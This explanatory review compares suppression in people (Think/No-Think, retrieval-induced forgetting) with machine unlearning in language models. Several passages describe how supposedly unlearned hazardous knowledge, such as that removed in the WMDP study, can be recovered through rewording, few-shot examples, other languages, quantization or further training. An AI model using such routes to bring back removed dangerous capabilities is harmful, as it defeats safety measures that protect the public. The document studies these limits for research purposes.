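# Collateral forgetting and rebound when concepts are suppressed in people and in neural networks

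## What suppression, collateral forgetting and rebound mean

Suppression is any attempt to make a specific memory or concept less available. Psychologists study it in people who try to keep a memory out of mind. Computer scientists study it in neural networks, usually under the name *unlearning*, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned some chosen data or concept. Both report similar problems. Suppression can also impair knowledge it wasn't meant to affect, which is called *collateral forgetting*, and the target can return, which is called *rebound*.

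Anderson and Green (2001), in *Suppressing unwanted memories by executive control*, reported that people who repeatedly keep a memory out of awareness find it harder to recall later. College students learned 40 word pairs, such as *ordeal–roach*. They then saw *ordeal* on a screen for four seconds and had to look at it without letting *roach* come to mind. Psychologists call this the Think/No-Think task, because for other pairs the students did have to recall the partner word. The students later recalled fewer of the words they had suppressed 16 times than of the *baseline items*, pairs they had learned but had neither recalled nor suppressed in the meantime.

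*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in a neural network. Li, Pan and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, then tried to remove that knowledge from Zephyr-7B, an open language model. Its score on the dangerous biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Its score on ordinary virology exam questions also fell, from 52.4% to 25.9%, and its college biology score fell from 68.1% to 63.2%. The average over MMLU, a broad exam that covers many school and university subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, so the loss of virology would not be apparent from the average alone.

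Whether such a loss counts as collateral depends on what the target includes. Li and colleagues used virology to check what the model had kept, so they counted the loss as damage. Many requests define the target less clearly. Tan and Gong (2025), in *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models*, give the example of a request to unlearn a public figure, which leaves open whether that person's actions and works should go as well. Some spillover may also be necessary to remove the target. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, note that a model can rebuild a removed capability from harmless fragments, so complete removal would have to include the fragments too. Other spillover is unnecessary. For example, an unlearning method may suppress knowledge of one researcher along with another merely because their names often appear together in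 the training text.

### How a model stores knowledge, and how engineers try to remove it

A language model is a network of simple units in layers, joined by numerical *weights*. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next word. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the *loss*, a number that is large when the model gave the actual next word a low probability. The trained model's knowledge of anthrax lies in the weights that produce the right continuations, and many of those weights also serve other topics. There is no separate entry for anthrax that an engineer could look up and delete.

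It is still unsettled how thoroughly topics mix inside a network. A concept need not correspond to any single neuron, so researchers had turned to specially constructed features to describe a model's computation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that neurons give an equally sparse description. Knowledge may therefore be less spread out than many had assumed. But a small circuit can still share neurons with other circuits, and that overlap is enough for suppressing one topic to damage others.

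*Fine-tuning* means continuing the training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen body of text. The basic unlearning recipe is fine-tuning with two goals at once. The engineer collects a *forget set*, the material the model should lose, and a *retain set*, material it should keep, and adjusts the weights to make this sum small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

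The number α sets how heavily damage to the retain set counts.

One common forget term reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to raise the loss on the forget set, which makes its sentences less probable. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) writes this term as the summed log-probability of the forget-set words, which the procedure minimises. Because a log-probability has no lower limit, the term itself sets no stopping point, and it doesn't specify what the model should produce instead.

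Li and colleagues scrambled the model's activations, the intermediate values that each layer computes as the model reads. Their method pushes the activations at one early layer towards a large random vector when the model reads hazardous text, and penalises any departure from the original model's activations when it reads retain text. The retain set was a collection of Wikipedia articles, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that such text does not specify exactly which knowledge to remove and which to keep. They had also assembled a retain set of general biology papers, but the method worked better with text unlike the forget set, because the model was less likely to relearn the removed material from it. Protecting the model's knowledge of virology therefore tended to work against the removal.

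### Three operations under one name

Anderson and Green asked students to stop a memory by an effort of will when they saw a reminder of it, and a later test could detect the effect. A language model in ordinary use has no counterpart to this. It can follow an instruction to avoid a topic, but its weights stay fixed while it runs, so avoiding the topic does not make it harder to reach in the next conversation.

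An instruction in a prompt, such as "do not mention cockroaches", adds text to the model's input but leaves the model itself unchanged. The closest human match is a control experiment by Anderson and Green, in which sixteen students had to recall the partner word without saying it aloud. Their later recall did not decline, however often they had held the word back. In both cases the output is blocked but the memory survives. The match is weaker for retrieval, because the students deliberately brought the word to mind each time, while the absence of a concept from a model's output does not show whether it was active inside the model.

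Directed forgetting, in which an experimenter tells people to forget a list they have just learned, is an imperfect match for a prompt because its effect outlasts the instruction. Tempel, Niederée and colleagues (2019), in *Temporarily Unavailable*, also point out that the effect appears only if people go on to learn a second list.

Like a long run of No-Think trials, a change to the weights has a lasting effect, but the two procedures have little else in common. In those trials the students saw *ordeal* and never *roach*, whereas the usual unlearning method gives the model the text it is supposed to forget. An engineer chooses the examples and an algorithm computes the change, so the model itself exercises no control. The experiment also had no equivalent of the retain set, since nobody worked to preserve the rest of a student's memory while the student suppressed one word.

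### Gone, or present but out of reach

People can fail to recall something because the memory no longer exists or because the present cue does not reach it. In 1966, Tulving and Pearlstone distinguished *available* memories, which are still stored, from *accessible* ones, which can be retrieved with the cue at hand. Tempel and colleagues argue that inhibition, the active weakening of a memory, does not fit either term well. It impairs recall whatever the cue, as if the memory were lost, but the memory can come back, so they call it "temporarily unavailable". Sha, Pereira Nunes and Haller (2024), in *"Forgetting" in Machine Learning and Beyond*, describe a related idea from the psychology of learning, in which forgetting is a loss of retrieval strength, separate from the storage strength that learning builds up.

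In people, researchers can only infer which of these has happened. When Anderson and Green tested recall of *roach* with a new cue, "insect r___", it was still below baseline. The deficit therefore extended beyond the original cue, *ordeal*, but this does not show that the memory was gone.

For models, "gone" can be defined exactly. The 2026 position paper uses as its reference point the model that would have resulted from training on everything except the forget set. Methods that only make certain answers less likely, or teach the model to refuse, have a different goal. Because full retraining is expensive, engineers usually judge unlearning by the model's outputs, which can be misleading. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, classes most gradient-based methods as "behavioral suppression", which may leave the knowledge in the weights. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You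 Think* (2024) warns that treating removal and output suppression as interchangeable confuses people about what unlearning can do for legal compliance.

There is good evidence that much unlearned material is only out of reach:

- Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that simple rewording, or placing five worked examples before the question, could raise accuracy on supposedly unlearned material more than tenfold.
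- In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), facts unlearned in one language stayed easier to reach in other languages.
- *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes work in which quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely, brought unlearned knowledge back.

The quantization result is perhaps the most telling, because rounding the weights cannot add facts, so any answers that return must still have been stored in them. Changing the cue gave opposite results in the two fields. In Anderson and Green's study, participants still had trouble recalling the suppressed word when given a new cue, whereas rewording the prompt often reveals that a model's knowledge is intact.

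The evidence is mixed on whether the Zephyr method removes knowledge. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, known as linear probes, to read the right answers off the activations of unlearned models, and the probes did little better than chance. But further training on the forget set restored performance in a related model, and Li and colleagues concede that altering only three layers perhaps obscures knowledge more than it removes it. Unlearning more aggressively is not an easy fix, since *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a choice between unlearning that others can reverse and unlearning that ruins unrelated abilities.

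### Recovery and rebound

*Recovery* is the return of suppressed material towards its earlier level, without exceeding it. *Rebound* is a stronger effect, in which the material becomes more available than in a matched comparison where it was never suppressed.

Suppose a group of people can recall 80% of a set of words. They suppress the words, and recall drops to 50%. A week later it is 70%. The 20-point rise is a recovery, since recall is still below 80%. Whether it is also a rebound depends on the level of recall, a week later, for comparable words that nobody suppressed.

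| Suppressed words, a week later | Comparable words never suppressed, a week later | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | Recovery only |
| 70% | 60% | Recovery, and also rebound |

In the lower row, the comparison words have dropped from 80% to 60% through ordinary forgetting, so the suppressed words, at 70%, are now ahead of them. Without the comparison words, the two rows would look identical. Comparing 70% with the 50% measured just after suppression would not distinguish them either, because any recovery would then count as a rebound.

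A stored model does not change over time, so the matched comparison for an unlearned model is the original model after the same further training. Suppose the original scores 80% and the unlearned version 50%, and further training raises them to 90% and 85%. The unlearned version now scores above the 80% it had before unlearning, but this is not rebound because it still scores below the original after the same training.

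Another comparison gives the same extra training to a model that never saw the target material. This shows how much of a rise in score comes from new learning and how much draws on something left behind. A post on the forum LessWrong, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, shows why such checks matter. Training on unrelated mathematics problems raised scores on the dangerous-knowledge questions for five of six unlearning methods. But for one method, the MMLU score also rose, which suggests that the model had simply become better at answering questions.

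### Who has compared human and machine forgetting

Computer scientists have mostly used psychology and neuroscience to motivate their designs. *Temporarily Unavailable* reviews human inhibition to inform software that manages personal files, where hiding what is irrelevant for now may be more useful than deleting it. *Learn to Forget* (2020) models an unlearning method on "active forgetting" in the brain, in which certain cells release dopamine that speeds the loss of a memory. *Hypnopaedia-Aware Machine Unlearning via Psychometrics of Artificial Mental Imagery* (2024) uses unlearning to remove backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and likens it to motivated forgetting. Sha and colleagues treat human forgetting as a useful function that machine learning could copy. Tan and Gong argue that models should unlearn concepts as well as individual training examples, since people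 forget at several levels, from single events to abstract knowledge.

Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, draw on psychology more directly. Their method balances a term that keeps the model useful against one that limits how much an observer could learn from the model about whether the unwanted records contributed to it. They call this "blur + reinforce", and cite Think/No-Think experiments as support for the blurring and retrieval practice as support for the reinforcing.

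The support is weak, because Anderson and Green's students still recalled most of the words they had suppressed. An observer could easily have told them apart from people who had never learned the pairs. Reinforcing can itself cause collateral damage, because practising some members of a group can make people forget the others, which psychologists call *retrieval-induced forgetting*.

Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested a prediction from a theory of human memory. In that theory, activation spreads between linked ideas, so a well-connected fact should be easier to recall. They scored questions about Harry Potter and US senators by how well connected the names in each question were, and tested four models. Before unlearning, the models answered better-connected questions correctly more often (correlations of 0.39 to 0.51). Training the models to give generic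 replies weakened the correlations to between 0.16 and 0.33, while raising the loss on the forget set made them negative, between −0.14 and −0.25.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the generic-reply method quiets the answers but leaves the pathways intact, while the other method does the most damage where facts share weights. They also rewrote poorly connected questions to name an extra character or bill. After this change, correct answers rose from 11% to 69% under the generic-reply method and fell from 13% to 4% under the other method. The added name is also a hint, but a hint alone would hardly explain the fall. A larger concern is that they tested only one method of each kind, so the difference may be specific to those two algorithms rather than true of quieting and damaging in general.

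## Experiments in which people suppress a learned memory

The Think/No-Think task, which Anderson and Green introduced in 2001, has become the usual way to study deliberate suppression of a specific memory. Its main finding, *suppression-induced forgetting*, is that people later recall fewer of the items they suppressed than of comparable items they left alone. The average effect is small, some careful attempts to reproduce it have failed, and psychologists disagree about whether suppression weakens the memory itself.

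### The task, phase by phase

Laboratories vary the details of the experiment, but Wiechert, Loewy and colleagues (2023) used a fairly typical version in *Suppression-induced forgetting*. They designed it after consulting other researchers in the field, and fixed the procedure and analysis before collecting any data.

In the learning phase, participants saw 54 word pairs, such as *waffle–maple*, for five seconds each. They then saw the first word of each pair, the *cue*, and tried to say its partner, the *target*. After a mistake, the screen showed the right answer, and the pair came up again later. Participants continued until they had recalled every pair once, whereas Anderson and Green had required them to recall only half. The higher standard is useful because people can't practise suppressing a word that wouldn't have come to mind anyway.

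Participants then saw cues one at a time, for 3.5 seconds each. If the cue was green, they said the target aloud. If it was red, they had to keep the target out of mind without putting another thought in its place. Twelve green and twelve red cues appeared twelve times each, so every participant went through 144 suppression trials.

Participants did not expect the memory test at the end. Wiechert and colleagues had told them the study was about attention, because people who expect a test have a reason to rehearse the red items in secret. Participants now had to recall every target, regardless of its cue's colour. In the *same-probe test*, they saw the original cue, *waffle*. In the *independent-probe test*, they saw a new cue related to the target, followed by the target's first letter (*tree–m*). Everyone took both tests, in random order.

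Baseline items are necessary because comparing suppressed words only with Think words mixes the effect of suppression with the effect of practice. On the same-probe test, participants recalled 98% of the Think words and 79% of both the suppressed words and the baseline words. The gap therefore arose because practice improved recall of the Think words, not because suppression reduced recall of the suppressed words.

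Baseline words must also be as memorable as the suppressed ones. Experimenters therefore rotate the lists, so that the words one person suppresses serve as another person's baseline. On Wiechert and colleagues' independent-probe test, people in one of the three rotations recalled 71% of suppressed words and 81% of baseline words, the pattern expected from suppression-induced forgetting. In another rotation, people recalled more suppressed words than baseline words. Recall of suppressed words was similar across rotations, and the difference came mainly from which words served as the baseline. With only one rotation, the experiment could have suggested either that suppression impairs recall or that it improves it.

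### How large the effect is

The broadest summary of the evidence is *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression* (Clark, Todorovic and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 500 effects from 120 studies. It puts the average effect at a *d* of about 0.20 to 0.40, where *d* is the difference between two conditions divided by the typical spread of scores.

| Test | Average loss compared with baseline |
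|---|---|
| Same probe | About 6% |
| Independent probe | 5 to 6% |
| Recognition (people see the item and judge whether they studied it) | 2 to 4% |

When each person suppresses twelve words, a drop of six percentage points in recall amounts to less than one extra word forgotten per person. A single participant's score is therefore almost useless as evidence, and a small study can easily miss the effect.

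Clark and colleagues also found that the effect varied substantially between studies. They used prediction intervals, which estimate where the true effect of a new study would probably fall. Part of the variation came from the type of material, as forgetting was greater for autobiographical memories and worries about the future than for words or pictures. On same-probe tests, forgetting also increased with the number of suppression trials. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Stronger* (Hulbert and Anderson, 2018) reports one group whose recall fell from 81% for words they had never suppressed to 76% after one suppression and 70% after sixteen.

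The effect of suppression also varies between people. *Memory suppression and its deficiency in psychological disorders* (Stramaccia, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) pooled 25 studies that compared healthy people with people who had a psychological disorder or scored high on a related trait.

| Group | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.28 | 0.14 to 0.43 |
| More depressed | 0.05 | −0.19 to 0.29 |
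| More anxious | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.02 |
| Stronger repressive coping style | 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.52 |

The negative value for anxious people means they recalled suppressed items slightly better than baseline items. That would count as a rebound, though the interval nearly includes zero. People with a repressive coping style, who habitually avoid threatening thoughts and feelings, forgot the most. These are comparisons between existing groups, so they can't show whether weak control over memory makes people anxious or anxiety weakens that control. They suggest that the make-up of a sample affects how much forgetting an experimenter finds.

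Stramaccia and colleagues warn that publication bias may have inflated the figure for healthy people, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. The larger meta-analysis, by Clark and colleagues, seems less affected by this bias. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, a review by Niczyporuk (2025), reports that most of their tests found no sign of it.

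### Failed replications

Doubts about the effect arose soon after the task was introduced. *Failures to find suppression of episodic memories in the think/no-think paradigm* (Bulevich, Roediger and colleagues, 2006) describes three experiments that failed to reproduce Anderson and Green's result.

The study by Wiechert and colleagues is the more troubling failure, because they fixed their procedure, analysis and stopping rule in advance. They tested 150 people over video calls, with an experimenter present throughout. Participants recalled 78.6% of suppressed words and 79.1% of baseline words on the same-probe test, and 72.8% and 73.9% on the independent-probe test. The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The same-probe data were about eight times as likely if suppression had no effect as if it reduced recall, and the independent-probe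 data about six times as likely.

This does not quite contradict the meta-analysis. The 95% interval for the same-probe effect ran from −0.13 to 0.20, so the data are only just compatible with a true effect at the bottom of Clark and colleagues' range, and are not compatible with an effect of 0.40, at least for this procedure.

A more recent laboratory study, *Memory Suppression Does Not Slow Down, but Retrieval Practice Speeds Up* (Wolsink, Jacob and Merz, 2026), found mixed evidence that suppression causes forgetting. Its 80 participants recalled 87% of suppressed words and 89% of baseline words. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.040), but the Bayes factor was 0.89, close to the value of 1 at which the data favour neither side. Wolsink and colleagues also measured recall speed, because they suspected that scoring each word as remembered or forgotten was too crude and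 that suppression might slow recall instead. They found no reliable slowing.

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the failures, and some fit the evidence better than others.

Some participants may not follow the instructions. For example, they may check that they still remember the target after a red cue disappears. This is retrieval practice, which would offset any forgetting. In a sample of 497 people, those who reported doing this more showed less forgetting on both same-probe and independent-probe tests. But noncompliance is a poor explanation for the online result. Wiechert and colleagues excluded 15 people who reported breaking the rules, and the data still leaned towards no effect among the 63 who reported perfect compliance, though people may misreport what they did.

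In Wolsink and colleagues' study, 45 of the 80 participants said afterwards that they had expected a final recall test. This may not have affected how much they forgot. Wolsink and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who expected a test checked their memory more often but forgot about as much as everyone else.

Suppression is tiring and the task is long. Wiechert and colleagues chose twelve repetitions instead of sixteen partly to limit fatigue, and allowed short rests. Wolsink and colleagues ran 200 trials without a break and suggest that breaks and screening people for lack of sleep might have helped. Neither study varied the length of the session, so fatigue may have affected the results, but this wasn't tested.

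Wiechert and colleagues caution that their result may be specific to online testing. Herholz reports in a master's thesis that the same procedure gave a significant effect when people took part in person. That evidence is second-hand and comes from a weak source, but it suggests that the two settings are worth comparing with the same materials and instructions.

If researchers can use these explanations to blame any null result on poor conditions after the event, no null result can count against the effect. They can avoid this problem by specifying the right conditions beforehand. *Everything you ever wanted to know about the Think/No-Think task* (Nardo and Anderson, 2024) makes this easier by providing a detailed guide with tutorial videos, questionnaires and the code to run an experiment. A null result from a laboratory that followed the guide would be harder to dismiss.

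The strongest test of this kind is a replication across many laboratories, led by Jonathan Fawcett. Its protocol dates from 2023, and the team includes researchers who had found the effect as well as Bulevich, whose own attempts to find it had failed. *Controlling unwanted memories* (2021) describes the project as using two common forms of the instruction, avoiding the thought and substituting another for it. In December 2025, Niczyporuk described the project as ongoing. The programme for *Forgetting By Design* (2026), a symposium at the Association for Psychological Science's convention in Barcelona, listed a talk on the replication for 29 May 2026 but gave no results. Its summary of the whole symposium describes memory suppression as observable but sensitive to context, which would fit a small positive result or a mixed one.

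Fawcett is one of the two corresponding authors of the 2025 meta-analysis, which supports suppression-induced forgetting, and a co-author of the online study that failed to find it. Anderson, who devised the task, is also an author of the meta-analysis. The most plausible reading of the meta-analysis and the online study together is that the effect exists but is small, and that some procedures produce little or none of it.

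### Is the memory itself inhibited?

If the effect is real, it does not seem to come from people remembering the suppressed words but withholding them because they think the experimenter wants this. Anderson and Green paid participants for each word they recalled correctly, and the forgetting persisted.

Two serious explanations remain. On the *inhibition* account, stopping retrieval weakens the target memory itself. On the *interference* account, the target memory is as strong as ever, but during the red trials people learn a new response to *waffle*, perhaps thinking of something else or letting their mind go blank. At the test, this response makes *maple* harder to recall.

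Anderson and Green used the independent-probe test to distinguish competition at the cue from a weakened memory. Nobody has learned a new response to the probe *tree*, so ordinary competition should disappear, while a weakened memory should be hard to recall whatever the cue. The cues need to be chosen with some care. In *The impact of retrieval suppression on conceptual implicit memory*, for instance, the target *zebra* had the cue *safari* and the independent probe *hoof*, both only weakly linked to *zebra*.

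Clark and colleagues' averages favour inhibition here, since the loss was almost as large with new cues as with the old ones. Single experiments are less consistent. Hulbert and Anderson compared people who had experienced more or less trauma, in two experiments:

| Experiment and group | Same probe: baseline | Same probe: suppressed 16 times | Independent probe: baseline | Independent probe: suppressed 16 times |
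|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, less trauma | 79% | 74% | 74% | 80% |
| 1, more trauma | 81% | 70% | 78% | 73% |
| 2, less trauma | 78% | 73% | 51% | 51% |
| 2, more trauma | 82% | 73% | 59% | 50% |

Same-probe recall fell in all four groups. Independent-probe recall fell only in the two groups with more trauma, and it rose in one of the other two. Hulbert and Anderson interpret this to mean that people with more experience of trauma have better control over memory. Forgetting is evidently harder to obtain with a new cue than with the original one.

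*Implicit tests* provide a second line of evidence. The experimenter doesn't ask participants to remember anything, but looks for traces of the memory in how they perform another task. Participants are therefore unlikely to withhold the memory deliberately, and the original cue need not appear. Niczyporuk cites Gagnepain, Henson and Anderson (2014), who found that suppression reduced a memory's unconscious influence, and Hertel and colleagues (2018), who found that most people showed forgetting on indirect tests but habitual ruminators did not.

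Brain imaging shows that during No-Think trials, activity rises in parts of the right prefrontal cortex, a region involved in control, and falls below its usual level in the hippocampus, which is important for retrieving memories. Niczyporuk reports that activity in these regions during suppression predicts how much people later forget. The control process also resembles the one that halts a movement. *Preventing a Thought from Coming to Mind Elicits Increased Right Frontal Beta* reports that stopping a thought and stopping an action both increased beta rhythm over the right frontal area. When tested with the original cues, participants in that study recalled 82.5% of suppressed words and 87% of baseline words.

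Most of these recordings were made while people were suppressing a memory. Low hippocampal activity at that moment shows that they were not retrieving the memory, but it does not show what happened to the memory afterwards. Meyer and Benoit (2022) examined this more directly by scanning people as they recalled scenes they had previously suppressed. The brain patterns for those scenes reappeared more weakly, and people remembered the scenes less vividly. The cause is still unclear, because a memory that faces competition might also reappear weakly. *Tracing memory suppression and transformation*, a recent review, similarly argues that the imaging results are consistent with inhibition but don't establish one causal pathway behind every case of suppression-induced forgetting.

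Tomlinson and colleagues (2009) challenged the inhibition account most directly. They argued that the reasoning behind the independent probe only works if recall is a single step. In many models of memory, a person first locates a stored trace and then recovers the word from it. If new learning interferes with the second step, a person given a fresh cue such as *tree* can find the right trace and still fail to recover the word. Interference would then cause forgetting with every cue, which is the pattern that psychologists had taken as proof of inhibition.

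They tested the idea by adding a condition in which participants responded to certain cues by quickly pressing a key, with no instruction to keep anything out of mind. On the later independent-probe test, participants forgot the words for these cues as often as the words they had tried to suppress. A simple computer model with two-step recall and no inhibition reproduced the results.

This means the independent probe is no longer a decisive test, but it does not rule out inhibition, because pressing a key quickly might itself interrupt retrieval and so involve some of the same stopping process. Interference also does not easily explain the amnesic shadow, in which people forget unrelated things they saw close to a No-Think trial. Taken together, the evidence for inhibition is good, but no single finding rules out interference.

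### Stopping a thought or replacing it

Early experiments let participants avoid the memory however they liked, but later ones often specify a method. In *direct suppression*, people block the memory without thinking of anything else in its place. In *thought substitution*, they think of something else instead, such as *syrup* whenever they see *waffle*. Stramaccia and colleagues found considerably more forgetting in healthy people when the instructions specified either method than when they specified none. They also link direct suppression to the right prefrontal cortex reducing activity in the hippocampus, and substitution to a left prefrontal region that helps select between memories.

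Substitution and direct suppression should produce different patterns of forgetting. A substitute competes with the target at the original cue, so substitution should cause more forgetting on the same-probe test than on an independent-probe test, which uses a new cue. Direct suppression, if it inhibits the target itself, should also cause forgetting with new cues. Clark and colleagues found this pattern across studies. Substitution was associated with more forgetting than direct suppression on same-probe tests and less on independent-probe tests.

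That result is hard to explain by interference alone. If competition were the only cause of forgetting with new cues, substitution should produce a lot of it, because it creates the most obvious competitor. However, the comparison is between different studies, which may have differed in more than their instructions.

Wolsink and colleagues compared the two methods in one experiment, with 40 people assigned to each, and found no difference. The comparison was weak because they used only the same-probe test, had too few people to detect a modest difference, and let participants invent their own substitutes. In earlier studies that found a benefit from substitution, participants had learned specific substitutes beforehand, which probably competed more strongly with the original memory.

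### Harder to recall, but not erased

Whichever account is right, suppression causes far less forgetting than erasure would. People who have suppressed a pair a dozen times or more still give the right answer to the original cue roughly 70 to 90% of the time.

Suppression can also reduce how much detail people recall. In *Direct Suppression as a Mechanism for Controlling Unpleasant Memories in Daily Life*, participants learned to associate objects with unpleasant scenes, suppressed some of the scenes, and later described them. They could identify 93% of the suppressed scenes, compared with 99% of the baseline scenes, and they gave fewer details about the suppressed ones (9.8 on average, compared with 11.1). A test that scored each scene only as remembered or forgotten would have missed this loss of detail.

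The words that people fail to recall are harder to interpret, because people may still remember a word even if they fail to recall it with either cue. Experimenters also cannot attribute a particular failure to suppression. Participants in the online study failed to recall about a fifth of their baseline words through ordinary forgetting, so the effect of suppression can be detected only as a difference between averages.

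## Experiments on what else people forget

When people work to control one memory, they can lose others. Psychologists have found two kinds of this collateral forgetting. In retrieval-induced forgetting, recalling one word can make another with a related meaning harder to recall. For example, recalling *orange* can make people worse at recalling *banana*, because the cue *fruit* leads to both. In the amnesic shadow, people forget something unrelated, such as a photograph of a peacock, because they saw it shortly before or after suppressing a word.

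### Recalling one word can make people forget another

Anderson, Bjork and Bjork (1994), in *Remembering Can Cause Forgetting*, introduced the usual experiment on retrieval-induced forgetting. In their first version, 36 students studied eight categories of six words each, presented in pairs such as *fruit–orange*. They then practised recalling half of the words from half of the categories, three times each, using hints such as *fruit–or___*. After 20 minutes of unrelated reasoning problems, they took an unexpected test in which they saw each category name and had 30 seconds to recall all of its words.

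The students had therefore practised some fruits but not others, and had practised nothing from four of the categories. Words from those four categories serve as the baseline items. Goodmon and Anderson (2011) used the same kind of design in *Semantic integration as a boundary condition on inhibitory processes in episodic retrieval*, and their averages make a convenient worked example.

| Type of word | Illustration | Recalled at the final test |
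|---|---|---|
| Practised | *orange* | 81% |
| Baseline, from a category with no practice | *vodka* | 68% |
| Unpractised, from a practised category | *banana* | 55% |

Practice raised recall of the practised words to 13 percentage points above baseline and lowered recall of their neighbours to 13 points below it. Only the drop below baseline counts as forgetting. Recall in the 1994 experiment was lower overall but followed the same pattern, at 74% for practised words, 48% for baseline words and 38% for neighbours.

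The students in these experiments were trying to remember *orange*, not to forget anything, and *banana* became harder to recall because it competed for the same cue. The results show that recalling one item can impair memory for related items, but the experiments didn't test whether suppressing an item has the same effect.

The effect extends to general knowledge as well as lists that people have just learned. Johnson and Anderson (2004), in *The Role of Inhibitory Control in Forgetting Semantic Knowledge*, asked people to produce up to eight items of general knowledge in response to a cue. A seemingly unrelated word-association test then showed that a competing concept, which they had not produced, had become less accessible. This makes the comparison with language models a little closer, since most of what unlearning could damage is general knowledge.

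### How large the effect is, and when it disappears

Murayama, Miyatsu and colleagues (2014), in *Forgetting as a Consequence of Retrieval*, pooled 512 samples from 143 papers. The average effect was a *g* of 0.35 (*g* is *d* corrected for small samples), and raw recall fell by about 9 percentage points. They calculated that it would take more than 56,000 unseen null results to make the average non-significant, so selective publication is very unlikely to have created the effect, though it may have inflated it.

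Part of the loss happens during the final test. If people can recall the fruits in any order, they tend to give the practised ones first, and each word they say makes the rest harder to remember. Experimenters can prevent this by asking for one word at a time. The loss then falls from about 11 points to 5, which is close to the average loss for words that people deliberately suppress.

| Condition | Average effect (*g*) | 95% interval |
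|---|---|---|
| People choose the order of recall | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Experimenter controls the order | 0.22 | 0.19 to 0.26 |
| Common category members, order controlled | 0.49 | 0.20 to 0.78 |
| Rare category members, order controlled | 0.00 | −0.37 to 0.39 |
| Text with its sentences scrambled, order controlled | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.42 |
| The same kind of text in coherent order, order controlled | 0.01 | −0.15 to 0.17 |

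Collateral forgetting does not seem to affect rare members of a category, such as *guava*. The usual explanation is that *guava* hardly comes to mind when someone tries to complete *fruit–or___*, so it does not compete with the answer. The estimate for rare members is imprecise because only four samples compared common and rare words while controlling the order of recall.

Links to the practised material also protect unpractised material from being forgotten. Goodmon and Anderson found strong forgetting when the two sets of words had few associations and no forgetting when they had many. Participants did not have to use the associations deliberately. Anderson and McCulloch (1999), in *Integration as a general boundary condition on retrieval-induced forgetting*, had earlier found less forgetting when people connected the items for themselves while learning them.

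Links between items protect unpractised ones from being forgotten only if they connect them to practised ones. *Retrieval-induced remembering and forgetting* (Bäuml and Kliegl, 2025) describes an experiment in which people looked for similarities among words they had studied. Comparing practised words with unpractised ones eliminated the forgetting, but comparing the unpractised words only with each other did not. Apparently, when *banana* is linked to *orange*, practising *orange* also helps people remember *banana*.

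Integration can even improve recall. *The Mechanisms Underlying Interference and Inhibition* (Kliegl and Bäuml, 2021) reviews studies in which people learned *house–rent* and later *house–lease*. The two answers normally interfere with each other. But people who noticed the change while learning, and remembered it at the test, could do better than with pairs that shared no cue, because each answer reminded them of the other.

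Similarity alone does not determine whether recalling one item makes people forget another. Finding differences between the members of a category can also prevent the forgetting, as Bäuml and Kliegl report, presumably because more distinctive memories compete less. The memories most likely to be forgotten are those that the same cue brings to mind but that have no useful connection to the item being recalled.

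The timing of practice also matters. In most experiments, practice follows study within five minutes. When it comes 10 or 20 minutes later, or after a day or two, recall of the unpractised items usually improves. Bäuml and Kliegl suggest that recalling part of an old episode brings back its setting, which helps people recall the rest. This limits how far the laboratory effect applies to everyday life, where people often think back to events from hours or days ago.

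It is less clear how long the forgetting lasts. According to Bäuml and Kliegl, many studies found it after a few minutes but not after 24 hours. Murayama and colleagues also found little effect after a day or more (0.09), but nearly half of those samples used texts, and some of the text studies aimed to produce the opposite result. When the text samples were excluded, the delayed effect was 0.40, as large as the immediate one.

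### Inhibition or interference

The dispute over what causes this forgetting closely resembles the one over suppression. On the inhibition account, people weaken their memory of *banana* during practice because it intrudes while they are trying to recall *orange*. On the interference account, the memory of *banana* is unharmed, but practice has made *orange* so strong an answer to *fruit* that it blocks *banana* at the test.

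Anderson and colleagues set out the simplest version of interference as a ratio:

$$P(\text{banana} \mid \text{fruit}) = \frac{\text{strength of the link from fruit to banana}}{\text{total strength of all links from fruit}}$$

Suppose *fruit* has six equally strong links, one of them to *banana*, so the chance of recalling *banana* is 1/6, or about 17%. If practice doubles the strength of three of the other links, the total strength rises from six units to nine and the chance drops to 1/9, or about 11%. Recall of *banana* falls by a third even though its link is as strong as before.

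This formula also predicts that if practice strengthens common and rare words by the same proportion, their unpractised neighbours will lose the same share of recall. In the 1994 experiment, practice improved recall of both kinds by similar proportions, within the limits of the data. But recall of common neighbours fell from 56% to 40%, a loss of 28%, while recall of rare ones fell from 41% to 35%, a loss of 15%. The inhibition account explains this difference more easily, since common words intrude more and so need more inhibition.

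Researchers have tried several other ways to separate the accounts:

- *A new cue.* Across 67 samples, Murayama and colleagues found a small but reliable effect of 0.16 with independent probes, such as *monkey* for *banana*, as inhibition predicts.
- *Reading instead of recalling.* Studying *fruit–orange* again also strengthens it, so on the interference account it should harm *banana*. The average effect was only 0.07, and zero lay within its interval.
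- *Practice that cannot succeed.* Some people tried to complete *fruit–wo___*, which matches no fruit. They strengthened nothing, yet later forgot studied fruits (0.28).
- *Benefit against cost.* In experiments that controlled the order of recall, larger gains for practised words did not go with larger losses for their neighbours. In experiments that left the order free, they did.

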